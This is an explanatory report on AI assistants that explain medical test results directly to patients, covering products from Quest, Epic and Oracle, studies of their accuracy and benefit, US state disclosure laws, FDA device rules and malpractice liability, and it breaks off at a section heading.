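Patients in the United States can already get AI explanations of their test results that no clinician has read. In 2026, the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics and the records companies Epic and Oracle launched assistants that explain results on request, and at least five health systems now offer Epic's assistant or a rival. None of the three companies appears to have published how often its explanations are wrong in live use, so a hospital that chooses direct release has to rely on error rates from studies and on its own checks.

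### The case for direct release

Patients can usually read the original report as soon as it is final, so holding back the explanation leaves them with only the harder text and doesn't protect them from the news. Robert Wachter, a medical technology expert at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), made a similar point about health chatbots in a Sentinel Colorado story: "The alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it."

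Requiring clinicians to sign off also leaves many results unexplained. In Stanford's first pilot, about half of the doctors did not use the drafts consistently, and some of them sent no comment. Clinicians are unlikely to find more time to review drafts. Patient-written messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, and office visits also rose (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*).

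A rough calculation shows what a hospital gains and loses. Suppose 1,000 patients have imaging reports and 0.9% of the AI drafts contain a clinically significant error. Suppose also that clinicians review only half of the drafts and catch half of the errors in those.

| Per 1,000 reports | Sign-off | Direct release |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get an explanation | 500 | 1,000 |
| Explanations with a clinically significant error | About 2 | 9 |
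| Patients left with only the original report | 500 | 0 |

Direct release would give 500 more patients an explanation and lead to about 7 more significant errors. In the Colorado study, four volunteers grasped the main point in 74% of cases with explanations and 60% without them. If explanations helped these 500 patients as much, about 70 more of them would grasp the main point.

The figure of 70 is only a rough guide, and a patient who misreads a mild sinus finding is harmed far less than one who misses a scan. The balance also depends on the type of report. At a severe error rate of 4%, the lower figure from the Munich trial, direct release would deliver about 30 more severe errors instead of 7, so the case for direct release is much weaker for cancer scans than for routine ones.

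Some patients will get an unreviewed explanation whatever the hospital decides. AI Directory's *Hospitals roll out health chatbots as more Americans ask AI for advice* cites a KFF poll in which one in three US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information. Of those, 41%, or about 14% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical details such as test results. OpenAI and Anthropic both present explaining complicated test results as a use for their chatbots, according to PBS's *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*.

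Muhammad Siddiqui, the chief information officer of Reid Health, argued for launching Epic's assistant there because free online AI can "sound certain when it's actually incomplete or wrong" and hospitals should offer patients something safer. An assistant in the portal has the patient's chart, and the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, protects what the patient types. But a portal assistant can also sound certain when it is wrong, and the newest general chatbots can use a patient's medical history too. Trevor Berceau, a research and development director at Epic, says in TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* that access to the chart makes a "pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety, but the article gives no figures to support this.

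The 14% also means that most patients have not given a chatbot their results. If clinicians are slow to sign off, these patients are more likely to go without an explanation than to get a bad one elsewhere.

Speed matters less for patients who open their results late. The review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* describes a study in which patients used the portal to view only 8.9% of laboratory results from emergency visits. They opened about half of those within 72 hours, but nearly 20% after two weeks or more, which would have given a clinician plenty of time to approve an explanation. The study predates the federal ban on information blocking, and patients probably look sooner and more often now. In another emergency department, the share of results viewed rose from 5% to 15% between April 2021 and April 2022.

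### The case against it

With direct release, the patient is the first person who could notice an error, but patients usually need the explanation because the report is hard to read. Rock Health's *Epic goes APE (Art, Penny, and Emmie)*, a commentary from a digital-health investment firm, points out that patients might also assume their clinician has vetted any tool in the portal. It cites figures showing that 89% of consumers are willing to share health data with their provider, compared with 13% for a health-technology company and 7% for a technology company. These figures measure willingness to share data rather than belief in an answer, but the two probably go together. A patient who reads the faulty nodule explanation in MyChart may therefore be less likely to double-check it than one who gets the same text from ChatGPT.

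One flaw can also affect many patients at once. If the prompt tells the model to leave out minor findings, and the model treats small nodules as minor, every patient with a small nodule may get an explanation that omits the follow-up scan. Each patient sees only their own explanation, but clinicians who review drafts can notice such a pattern and report it, as clinicians at Stanford did when the drafts skipped some laboratory tests.

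The other main objection is that bad news may arrive when nobody is there to help. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a 2026 randomized trial, cites the concern that ambiguous results in a portal can make patients more anxious and send them to the internet or their families for answers. This problem comes mainly from releasing reports immediately, which sign-off on the explanation doesn't prevent. A clear explanation may help by removing some of the ambiguity.

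Patients can learn bad news from a clear explanation that they would have missed in the report itself. Suppose a report describes "a spiculated mass, highly suspicious for malignancy." Some patients will not know what that means and will wait for their doctor to call. If the portal adds "this spot is very likely to be cancer," they will know at once, perhaps late on a Friday evening. Some would prefer that, while others would want to hear it from a person. On-demand explanations handle this better than automatically attached ones because the patient decides whether to ask.

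An on-demand assistant that can read only what the patient can should not undermine the delays that some states require for cancer reports, because it should have nothing to explain while the portal is holding back a pathology report. Sutter Health's *Emmie*, a page of answers for patients of the Californian hospital system, says that Epic's assistant has this limit. A hospital should test the limit before launch, because explaining even one hidden report could do real damage.

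### The UCSF survey on worry and waiting

The most relevant evidence on worry comes from a UCSF survey of 1,815 adults, which Juan Serna, Jae Ho Sohn and colleagues published in February 2026. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how it worked:

1. The researchers chose three real reports from lung cancer screening. One was negative for cancer, one was mixed, and one was highly suspicious for cancer.
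2. They used a secure version of ChatGPT to simplify each report, and a radiologist reviewed the results for accuracy.
3. Over five days in July 2025, volunteers from the online research panel Prolific read each original report and then its AI version. They answered questions after each text.

The volunteers reported better understanding and less anxiety after the AI versions. They were also more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling their doctor the same day. Sohn Lab's *AI-Generated Summaries Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports* states that the benefits were greatest among people who reported lower English and health literacy. RSNA's article does not give the size of these effects.

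The researchers asked the volunteers to put themselves in a patient's position, but someone who has just had a scan for lung cancer and is reading their own results may react quite differently. Serna and Sohn say studies with real patients would be needed before anyone could write guidance for patient care. They chose volunteers partly so that everyone would read the same reports, which makes the comparison cleaner.

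The order of reading may have inflated the benefit. Everyone saw the original before the AI version, so some of the improvement could come just from reading about the same result twice. A trial that gave half the volunteers only the original and the other half the original with the explanation would avoid this problem.

For a hospital choosing between sign-off and direct release, the survey's bigger limitation is that the radiologist reviewed the explanations. The survey supports giving patients accurate explanations, but it can't show what happens when some are wrong. Volunteers also rated their own understanding, which can hide misreadings.

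Sohn's colleagues in primary care are taking more calls from patients about their reports, so greater willingness to wait would help busy clinics, but only if the patients can safely wait. A patient whose scan is highly suspicious for cancer may be right to call the same day, and the faulty nodule explanation would probably make patients more relaxed than the correct one. A hospital that measures willingness to wait should look at urgent and routine results separately, and count it as a failure when a patient who needs to call urgently doesn't.

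### Scanslated and fixed definitions

A much larger study, covering 391,713 exams, followed families in live use, although the software was not a language model writing new text. From January 2024 through November 2025, children's hospitals at Stanford and Duke used Scanslated, the commercial service that also took part in the Vermont trial, to offer an interactive version of every pediatric imaging report through their portals.

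Royal Health's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from a company that includes Scanslated in its own patient portal, describes the process:

1. The radiologist finalizes the report as usual and does nothing extra.
2. The software searches the report for terms in its library. It also identifies the type of scan and the part of the body, which help it choose suitable definitions and diagrams.
3. The patient opens the report, with its original wording intact, and taps an underlined term to read the definition.

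Radiologists wrote the definitions, which cover more than 11,000 terms in English and Spanish. The approach is older than ChatGPT. *Patient-Friendly Radiology Reporting* (Kemp, Short and colleagues, 2022) studied interactive reports of this kind at seven outpatient imaging centers.

AuntMinnie calls Scanslated's software a classification algorithm, which sorts text into known categories. In this case, it matches terms in the report to entries in the library. A language model generates new sentences each time, so it can leave out a recommendation or add a measurement that isn't in the report. Scanslated cannot drop the follow-up scan from the nodule report, because the radiologist's original sentence, "Recommend follow-up chest CT in 6 to 12 months," stays on the screen.

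The software can still miss a term or choose the wrong definition for a word with two meanings. It also leaves the patient to work out what the report means as a whole. Someone who taps "pleural effusion" in the nodule report will learn that it means fluid around the lungs, but has to notice the word "No" in front of it. The patient also can't learn from the definitions that the follow-up scan is the most important part of the report.

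Few families used the interactive reports. Opening rates ranged from 5.4% for X-rays to 19.7% for MRI scans. Across all exams, according to AuntMinnie, families opened the interactive version 9% of the time and the standard report 50.5% of the time. Only about one in six families who had read the standard report went on to the interactive one. Those who did spent an average of 3.29 minutes on it, so they seem to have read it.

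In a survey, 92.6% of responding families said the explanations and diagrams improved their understanding, and 91% felt better prepared for follow-up visits. AuntMinnie's article does not give the response rate or the number of families who answered. Even if every family that opened an interactive report had responded, the survey would cover only 9% of exams. Families who found the report useless may also have closed it without answering. The 92.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many families would benefit if a hospital attached explanations to every report.

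The low opening rate suggests that most people who open the original report may never reach an explanation on a separate page. In Royal Health's portal, by contrast, the patient clicks "view report" and goes straight to the interactive version. Royal Health says that none of its clients has reported more calls from patients, and that some imaging centers have had far fewer. It gives no numbers, and it has an interest in selling the service.

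The Stanford and Duke researchers suggest exploring summaries of the full report next. A summary could explain to families what the result means as a whole, which separate definitions can't do. It would also bring back the risk of omissions and invented findings, so the absence of such errors in Scanslated's reports wouldn't be evidence that the summaries are safe.

### The assistants from Quest, Epic and Oracle

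Quest Diagnostics (2026) launched its AI Companion on March 2 for all adult users of its portal, MyQuest. The assistant uses Google's Gemini models. Quest says it serves one in three American adults each year, so many patients can now get an AI explanation of their blood tests even if their own hospital requires a clinician to sign off on such explanations. A hospital that sends its tests to Quest should find out what its patients see there.

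Epic introduced Emmie in August 2025, mainly to help patients navigate MyChart, and added a conversational version, Ask Emmie, in early 2026. Sutter Health was the first to go live, with an initial group of users, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26*. Reid Health followed in May, after a trial with its own employees. Epic announced another customer in August in *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026). A hospital that also uses Art, Epic's drafting tool for clinicians, can have clinicians sign off on some explanations and release others directly to patients.

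Oracle released its patient portal in the United States on August 12, 2026 (Oracle, 2026), eleven months after announcing the AI features (Oracle, 2025). Healthcare Dive reports that the portal uses OpenAI models.

| | Quest AI Companion | Emmie at Sutter Health | Oracle Health Patient Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it uses | Up to 20 Quest results from the past five years, plus age and sex | Notes, results, past visits and messages that the patient can see | The patient's record in Oracle's system |
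| Main warning | Don't start, stop or change treatment because of an answer unless your provider advises it | The AI can make mistakes, so talk to your provider before making health decisions | AI wrote the answer, so contact your care team for medical advice |
| What it is not meant to do | Diagnose or replace medical advice | Diagnose, give personalized medical advice or make care decisions | Diagnose, give medical advice or recommend treatment |
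| Route to a person | Helps the patient write questions for a provider | May suggest an appointment | Refers the patient to a provider or 911, and can book appointments |
| Can clinicians see the chat? | Quest's announcement describes no such access | No | Oracle's announcement doesn't address this |

#### What the assistants know about the patient

Quest's assistant has the least context. It receives the patient's results, age and sex, but not their illnesses or medicines unless the patient mentions them. For example, someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, will have a clotting test result above the usual range because the drug is supposed to raise it. An assistant given only the result may describe it as a cause for concern, whereas one with access to the medication list should be able to explain it.

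The "five years" in Quest's announcement is an upper limit, and Quest Diagnostics' *Want a clearer understanding of your lab results* adds a cap of 20 results. A patient with ten results a year would reach the cap after two years. People with chronic diseases have the most use for long-term trends, but they would reach the cap soonest because they have the most tests.

Emmie has more context, but descriptions of how much differ. In Epic's account of the Reid launch, Siddiqui says Emmie has a patient's test results from the last 12 months, while Epic says elsewhere on the same page that it draws on the patient's entire health history. The difference matters for slow changes, because a kidney value that has worsened a little each year for five years may look stable over 12 months.

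At Sutter, Emmie also can't use chart information from other organizations, even when their records are linked to Sutter's. If the nodule patient had an earlier CT at another hospital, Emmie couldn't tell whether the nodule was new. If the patient asked "has it grown?", Emmie should answer that it doesn't have the earlier scan. A hospital can easily test this by asking Emmie about patients whose previous scans were done elsewhere.

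#### Warnings and refusals

Quest's announcement includes a disclaimer that the assistant is for educational purposes and not for diagnosis, but it doesn't describe anything the assistant will refuse to write. The disclaimer therefore depends on patients to follow it. The announcement also promotes the assistant's ability to find trends "that may indicate health risks," and a patient may well take a list of health risks as a diagnosis.

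Oracle says that its software has "strong guardrails" against giving diagnoses and advice. The software marks AI text with a visual bar and cites its sources, so a careful patient can check an answer. According to Oracle's release notes, *May 2026 (26.04.01)* (2026), answers should also be neutral, factual and "non-interpretive". This restriction makes sense because models make more errors when they interpret results than when they restate facts.

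An assistant probably can't explain test results without interpreting them. One of Oracle's sample questions is "How am I managing my diabetes?" A list of blood sugar values would be factual but wouldn't answer the question, and an answer such as "fairly well" would be an interpretation. Patients who get only the list may ask a general chatbot instead.

Strict limits on advice could cause an assistant to omit recommendations that are already in the report. If a patient asks "do I need to do anything about this nodule?", the correct answer may be that the radiologist recommends another CT in 6 to 12 months. A badly tuned filter might block this along with the model's own advice, leaving the assistant to tell the patient only to contact the care team. Hospitals should therefore test whether an assistant still passes on the report's recommendations.

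According to Oracle's release notes, if a message suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, the assistant also gives a standard response and directs the patient to prevention resources or emergency support. This is a useful safeguard for someone who has just read bad news, but it can only help patients who type something about how they feel, and many will close the app instead.

#### Passing the patient to a person

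These products usually suggest that the patient contact the care team. At Sutter, Emmie may suggest an appointment, but it can't book one or message the care team. Berceau described a more direct version to TechTarget, in which a father asks about a child's pink eye and Emmie puts them in the queue for a video visit. Reid offers a symptom checker that can direct patients to urgent or emergency care, but only if they have a Reid primary care provider. The same product can therefore offer different help at different hospitals, and a hospital should judge the version it plans to use.

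PatientGPT, a rival assistant from K Health, connects patients most directly with a doctor. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched it in early 2026, and Atlantic Health added it to MyChart in August with same-day virtual primary care (Pennic, 2026, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*). K Health's chief executive, Allon Bloch, says in the Miami Herald's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided* that patients can sometimes see a doctor online within 15 minutes. The software collects the patient's questions and relevant parts of the record for that doctor. This could help someone who reads a frightening result in the evening, although the doctor on duty may never have met the patient and may not know what their oncologist is planning.

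A quick handoff still depends on someone realizing that the patient needs one. If the assistant leaves the follow-up scan out of its explanation, it is unlikely to suggest an appointment, and the patient has no reason to ask for one. Handoffs therefore help worried patients more than those whom a faulty explanation has falsely reassured. TechTarget cites early data in which 42% of people who used an AI chatbot did not follow up with a doctor. Many may not have needed to, but the figure suggests that a hospital can't count on the next appointment to correct an error.

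#### Who can see the conversation

When Ask Emmie launched, care teams could not see the chat transcripts. Sutter tells its patients that the chats are not part of their legal medical record and that their provider won't see them. If a patient says at the next visit that MyChart called a nodule harmless, the doctor cannot look up what Emmie wrote.

Epic's reason is privacy. Berceau says the company wants to share information where this builds trust, but not where it would undermine it. TechTarget cites a 2026 survey by the appointment-booking company Zocdoc in which a quarter of patients preferred to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms. Patients might ask less if they knew their doctor could read every question.

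This argument is stronger for symptoms than for test results, because the ordering clinician already has the result and an explanation of it reveals little new. A reasonable compromise would be a button that lets the patient send one answer to the clinician and keeps the rest of the chat private. The clinician could then correct a mistake in that answer, and the hospital would learn about it.

Quest's patients can do something like this by hand. They can't resume a chat after it ends, so Quest advises them to copy important answers into a secure document, which they can then show to their doctor. Most people will probably not think to do this until they need an answer and the chat is no longer available.

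#### Who uses an on-demand assistant

According to Reid Health's *MyReid Patient Portal*, patients have to turn on "Preview Features" in their account settings before they can use some of Emmie's functions. Emmie was available only in English when it launched there. These limits are sensible for a new product, but they make the early users an unusual group, probably more confident with technology than the average patient and better at spotting a strange answer.

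People with lower English and health literacy benefited most in the UCSF survey, but they are the least likely to find such a setting. Good feedback from early users would therefore not show that the assistant is safe or useful for everyone else.

### Harm in live use

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a measured harm, a formal complaint or a product withdrawal caused by an AI explanation from one of these assistants. This is only weak evidence of safety, because most of the assistants have been available for less than a year and some errors take longer to cause visible harm. If Emmie had left a follow-up scan out of its explanation to a patient with a nodule in May 2026, the scan would be due between November 2026 and May 2027. Nobody would call it missed until then, and a cancer that the scan would have found might not cause symptoms until much later.

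Even then, the doctor might not connect the missed scan with the explanation. The chat is not in the medical record, and the patient may not remember exactly what it said. At Sutter, patients can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which helps with answers that are confusing or obviously wrong. But a patient who has read a clear and comforting explanation has no reason to press thumbs-down for information it left out.

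The results that hospitals have published for Emmie concern tasks other than explaining test results. Fierce Healthcare reports that billing messages to customer service at Rush University Medical Center fell by 58%, and that Ochsner Health patients used Emmie to reschedule more than 14,900 appointments. These results are useful, but they don't show whether Emmie can explain a CT scan correctly.

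Epic does test Emmie's accuracy. Berceau told Newsweek, in the article that the Miami Herald republished, that an automated system runs thousands of variations of its tests and lets the company check Emmie's output daily. This should reveal whether a change to the model or the prompt has made the answers worse, but not what Emmie told a particular patient about an unusual report. If a language model grades the answers, the system may also miss many omissions, which models detect poorly.

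Doctors disagree about whether this is enough. In the same article, Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, calls the hospital assistants a "net positive" because they can help patients when clinics are closed, but asks how hospitals will monitor them. Bloch argues that doctors make mistakes too, and that going without good information or avoiding the doctor because of long waits could be "way worse." That may be true, but a hospital can't compare these risks without knowing how often the assistant is wrong.

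Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that tools for patients should meet the same standard as other clinical tools, and should be judged by how quickly someone detects and corrects errors before they cause harm. Direct release does badly by that measure if clinicians can't see the explanations and patients can't recognize the mistakes. A hospital can improve error detection without reading every chat. Before launch, it can run a few hundred of its past reports through the assistant and have clinicians check the answers. It can also require access to a sample of real explanations, with patients' names removed, as a condition of the contract.

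## Disclosure and medical-device rules

In California, a hospital must tell patients that AI wrote an explanation of their test results unless a licensed clinician has read it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, is also more lenient toward software that drafts text for a clinician than toward software that advises patients. Neither set of rules bans direct release, but a hospital that chooses it will find it harder to determine whether its software is a medical device.

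### California's AB 3030

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) took effect in January 2025. It applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The act covers explanations of test results but not messages about scheduling and billing.

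The two requirements fall away if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. For the four arrangements, this means:

| Arrangement | Is a label required? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off by the radiologist or pathologist | No, if the specialist has read and reviewed the text | |
| Sign-off by the ordering clinician | No, on the same condition | |
| Automatic attachment | Yes | Prominently at the beginning of the explanation |
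| On-demand explanation | Yes | Prominently throughout, if the patient is in a chat |

An audio message needs a spoken disclaimer at the start and the end, and a video needs one on screen throughout. A California hospital that makes videos from edited text, as Emory did, should have someone watch the video too, because it isn't clear that reviewing the text exempts the video from the disclaimer requirement.

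Telling patients to "contact your care team" probably doesn't meet the second requirement, because the act requires instructions on how to do so. Including a phone number or a link to the message page would be safer, especially if the assistant can't pass on messages.

The reviewer can be anyone with a license or certificate under the state's health professions code, which covers nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. They don't have to know the patient or have ordered the test. Someone without a license or certificate doesn't qualify, however well trained, and neither does a second language model.

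Whether a message needs a disclosure label depends on whether a clinician actually reviewed it. If a hospital automatically releases drafts that nobody has reviewed within two days, those messages need a label even though the hospital's policy requires clinicians to sign off. A draft that a clinician approved with one click and never read also needs a label, but the software will normally treat it as reviewed and leave the label off.

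Licensed hospitals and clinics that break the rule face the state's usual enforcement measures for health facilities. Physicians answer to the Medical Board of California or the Osteopathic Medical Board. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) reported that the boards expected to take complaints through their websites. The act has no provision for patients to sue and doesn't require hospitals to keep proof of review, so an investigator would depend on whatever the record system had logged. The act also doesn't directly regulate what the messages contain, as a post on LexBlog points out, so a faulty explanation complies if it is labeled correctly.

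### What the exemption rewards

A hospital that dislikes the label can avoid it by having clinicians approve drafts quickly. The act sets no minimum for a review, and the evidence on catch rates suggests that quick reviews miss many errors. In a Californian clinic, the faulty drafts that physicians in Biro's simulation read and sent unchanged would have gone out without a label.

Patients then don't know that AI wrote the text, and they may assume that their doctor did, which would give them less reason to compare it with the report. Some would want to know, since many of the Emory patients were not comfortable with the idea of unedited explanations, and a draft that a clinician has barely read is close to unedited.

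There is a reasonable argument against labelling AI-drafted messages that a doctor sends. The doctor takes on the message as their own, and nobody expects a label on the saved text that doctors have pasted into messages for years. If every message containing AI text had the same label, patients might stop noticing it and miss the warning on explanations that nobody had checked.

That reply is a good argument against using the same label for every message, but it doesn't justify telling patients nothing. The act allows a hospital to write "AI drafted this explanation and Dr. Lee reviewed it", which is accurate and distinguishes the message from an unreviewed one. The exemption would also be easier to defend if hospitals had to measure what share of AI errors their reviewers catch, since it assumes that review works.

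### Laboratories, vendors and other states

AB 3030 probably doesn't cover independent laboratories or software vendors. *California AB 3030* (Wrigley, 2024), a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the covered entities as health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. Quest's assistant, which the laboratory offers directly to patients, therefore seems to be outside the act. If a hospital's assistant explains the same blood test in the hospital's portal, that explanation needs a label.

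Hospitals that use Epic or Oracle software are responsible for making sure the vendor's screen shows the label in the right place. A second California law, AB 489, does apply to vendors. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that develop or deploy AI from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice.

Texas, unlike California, requires disclosure even when a clinician has reviewed the AI's output. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a provider who uses AI in a health care service must tell the patient no later than the day the service begins, except in an emergency. But the notice can come in the paperwork at the first visit, months before the patient reads an AI explanation, so it may be less useful than California's label.

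Another Texas law, SB 1188, covers practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on a patient's record. They must review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they use AI. The law may not cover an explanation that only rewords a report, but it probably covers one that suggests a diagnosis. Releasing that kind of explanation directly to patients would then be hard to reconcile with the duty to review.

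Utah's AI law is closer to California's. It requires licensed professionals to disclose generative AI in high-risk interactions, such as those that collect health information and give personal medical advice. The law defines generative AI as a system that works "with limited or no human oversight", so a draft that a clinician reviews and sends is probably exempt. A hospital system operating in several states could avoid sorting messages by state by labeling all AI explanations and naming any reviewer.

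### When the software is a medical device

Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act, which also led to the immediate release of test results, excluded several kinds of software from this definition, and two of these exclusions are relevant to AI explanations.

According to the FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019), the first covers software that stores, transfers, converts or displays laboratory results and clinicians' findings, along with general information about them. It doesn't cover software that its maker intends to interpret or analyze those results.

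The second is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions. The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
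2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a radiology report or a potassium level.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A tool that explains the nodule report meets the first two criteria because it works from the radiologist's text. Under direct release, it fails the third because its user is the patient. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The tool also fails the fourth criterion, because no professional is there to review anything.

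Clinician sign-off puts the tool in a much better regulatory position. Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that uses a radiologist's findings to propose a summary for a patient's radiology or pathology report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a health professional to review, revise and finalize. This example may have been meant for summaries within the report rather than plain-language explanations for patients, but the two tasks are similar.

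This is a decision not to enforce the rules, which is weaker than an exemption. In the FDA webinar slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) classify the example as meeting every criterion except the third, because it gives a single recommendation instead of options. The decision no longer applies if the software also analyzes the image, or if it bases its diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can trace to well-accepted sources. A model that adds its own follow-up advice from general knowledge could fall under the second condition.

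Drafts without a specific recommendation are more likely to meet the third criterion. The guidance lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the outputs that meet it, provided the software prepares them for a professional.

The FDA considers automation bias worse when time is short, and it doesn't accept software for time-critical decisions under the fourth criterion. A tool that drafts comments on routine cholesterol results is therefore easier to defend than one that interprets a dangerously high potassium level for a doctor who has to act within the hour.

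The criteria concern what the maker intends, so software doesn't become a regulated device just because a clinician approves its drafts unread. But switching a drafting tool to automatic release changes who the software is for, so a hospital should ask the vendor before the switch whether the product's regulatory position would still hold.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the January revisions incremental, and they did not change how software for patients is treated. The FDA's online guide is partly out of date. Its *Step 6* still lists any risk score for a specific disease as failing the third criterion, while the new guidance allows some risk scores for clinicians. Software for patients fails the criterion under both.

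### Rewriting a report and interpreting a result

A directly released explanation that fails the decision-support test may still qualify for the exclusion for displaying results, which doesn't require the user to be a professional. Whether it qualifies depends on what the software does with the result. The statuses below are an interpretation of the FDA's guidance, which doesn't address these sentences.

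| What the software does | Example | Likely status under direct release |
|---|---|---|
| Defines a term | "A pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs." | Not a device |
| Rewords a clinician's finding | "The radiologist recommends another CT scan in 6 to 12 months." | Uncertain, with a good argument that it is not a device |
| Judges a number | "Your potassium is too high." | Probably a device |
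| Interprets a trend | "Your kidneys have been getting worse for three years." | Probably a device |
| Estimates a risk | "You have a 12% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years." | A device |

Scanslated's fixed definitions fit the first row because they are general information about a finding. It is unclear whether a language model fits the second row, because it does more than display the radiologist's words. The FDA describes software that converts data from one format to another "in accordance with a preset specification", and a model that composes new sentences each time has no such specification. But a faithful rewording adds no medical judgment.

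The third row may seem strict because the FDA counts even flagging a value as out of range as analysis. Software can repeat a laboratory's note that a potassium result is high, but a model that works this out from the number is analyzing the result. Blood tests are therefore the harder case for the device rules as well as for accuracy.

For trends, the time between measurements also matters. The FDA treats a single glucose test as medical information, but it treats continuous glucose readings as a pattern, along with troponin tests (which check for heart damage) repeated over 24 hours. Yearly kidney tests probably count as separate results, which could keep a trend tool for clinicians within the exemption. A trend tool for patients would still fall outside it because it fails the third criterion.

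Vendors can also argue that their assistants are educational. The FDA does not regard software for general patient education as a device, even if it selects information to suit the patient. An assistant that finds an article about lung nodules fits that description better than one that tells patients what their own results mean. A disclaimer may not help much if the vendor also promotes the product as a way to find health risks, as Quest does. This may help explain Oracle's rule that answers should be "non-interpretive".

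If an assistant books appointments and also interprets trends in kidney test results, the FDA can regulate the interpreting function without treating the whole product as a device. The agency has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk device software, so not every device needs clearance before launch. A hospital considering direct release should get the vendor to state in writing which exclusion or enforcement policy it relies on for each function.

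### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

More specific rules may follow. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It contains 26 questions and does not yet change any rules.

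The paper would rank a software function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), functions for patients may need tighter controls because people without medical training are less able to recognize errors. An AI explanation would rank low for independence because it only informs. The harm it could do depends on the test result. The faulty nodule explanation, for example, could delay a cancer diagnosis.

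Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* describes a proposed "competency assessment", loosely modeled on how doctors train. A product would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. Manufacturers might also have to monitor the underlying language model. This matters for hospitals whose vendors build on another company's model, because that company could update the model without being asked.

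Comments closed on October 19. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported ranking by independence and harm, but asked the FDA to exclude from the framework any software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agrees, the distinction between rewording and interpreting results will matter even more, because a product that only rewords them would avoid the new requirements altogether.

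### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no counterpart to the American exemption for software that supports clinicians, so clinician sign-off alone doesn't exempt a product. Software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. If it provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions, it generally belongs in class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. Software that only stores or transmits a report is not a device, but it is unclear, much as in the United States, whether software that only rewords a report in plain language is one. The EU's AI Act also requires chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

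In Great Britain, whether the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the regulations, which derive from older EU rules that put much medical software in the lowest class. Manufacturers can usually declare compliance themselves for that class. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation, so a vendor that sells the same explanation tool in both places may need an outside assessment in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

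## Who is liable for an error

If an error in an AI explanation harms a patient in the United States, the patient's strongest claim will probably be against a clinician, either for approving the text or for failing to arrange follow-up. The claim against the software vendor will usually be the weakest. When clinicians review explanations, a clinician has approved any error that reaches a patient, whereas under direct release the hospital and the vendor must defend the text themselves. The basic rules of negligence are long settled, but as of early December 2026 no court appears to have applied them to a hospital's AI explanation of a test result.

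### What the patient must prove

Suppose the patient in the nodule example reads the faulty explanation and never books the follow-up CT. Two years later, doctors find that the nodule was a lung cancer and that it has spread. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to prove four things, which the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, lists in slides for a malpractice insurer:

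1. Duty: the defendant owed the patient reasonable care. Doctors and hospitals clearly owe it to their patients.
2. Breach: the defendant's care fell below the required standard.
3. Causation: the patient would have avoided the harm if the defendant had met the standard.
4. Harm: the patient suffered an injury, in this case a cancer that is now harder to treat.

Courts have traditionally compared a doctor's care with what reasonable doctors in the same specialty do. Under a 2024 restatement of malpractice law, which Mello quotes, the standard is instead what the profession regards as competent, so a doctor can't excuse poor care by showing that many others do the same. Reviewers could easily get into the habit of approving drafts within seconds, and that habit would not protect them under the newer standard. Restatements are influential summaries of the law, but they bind a state's courts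 only if those courts adopt them.

### The correct report in the same portal

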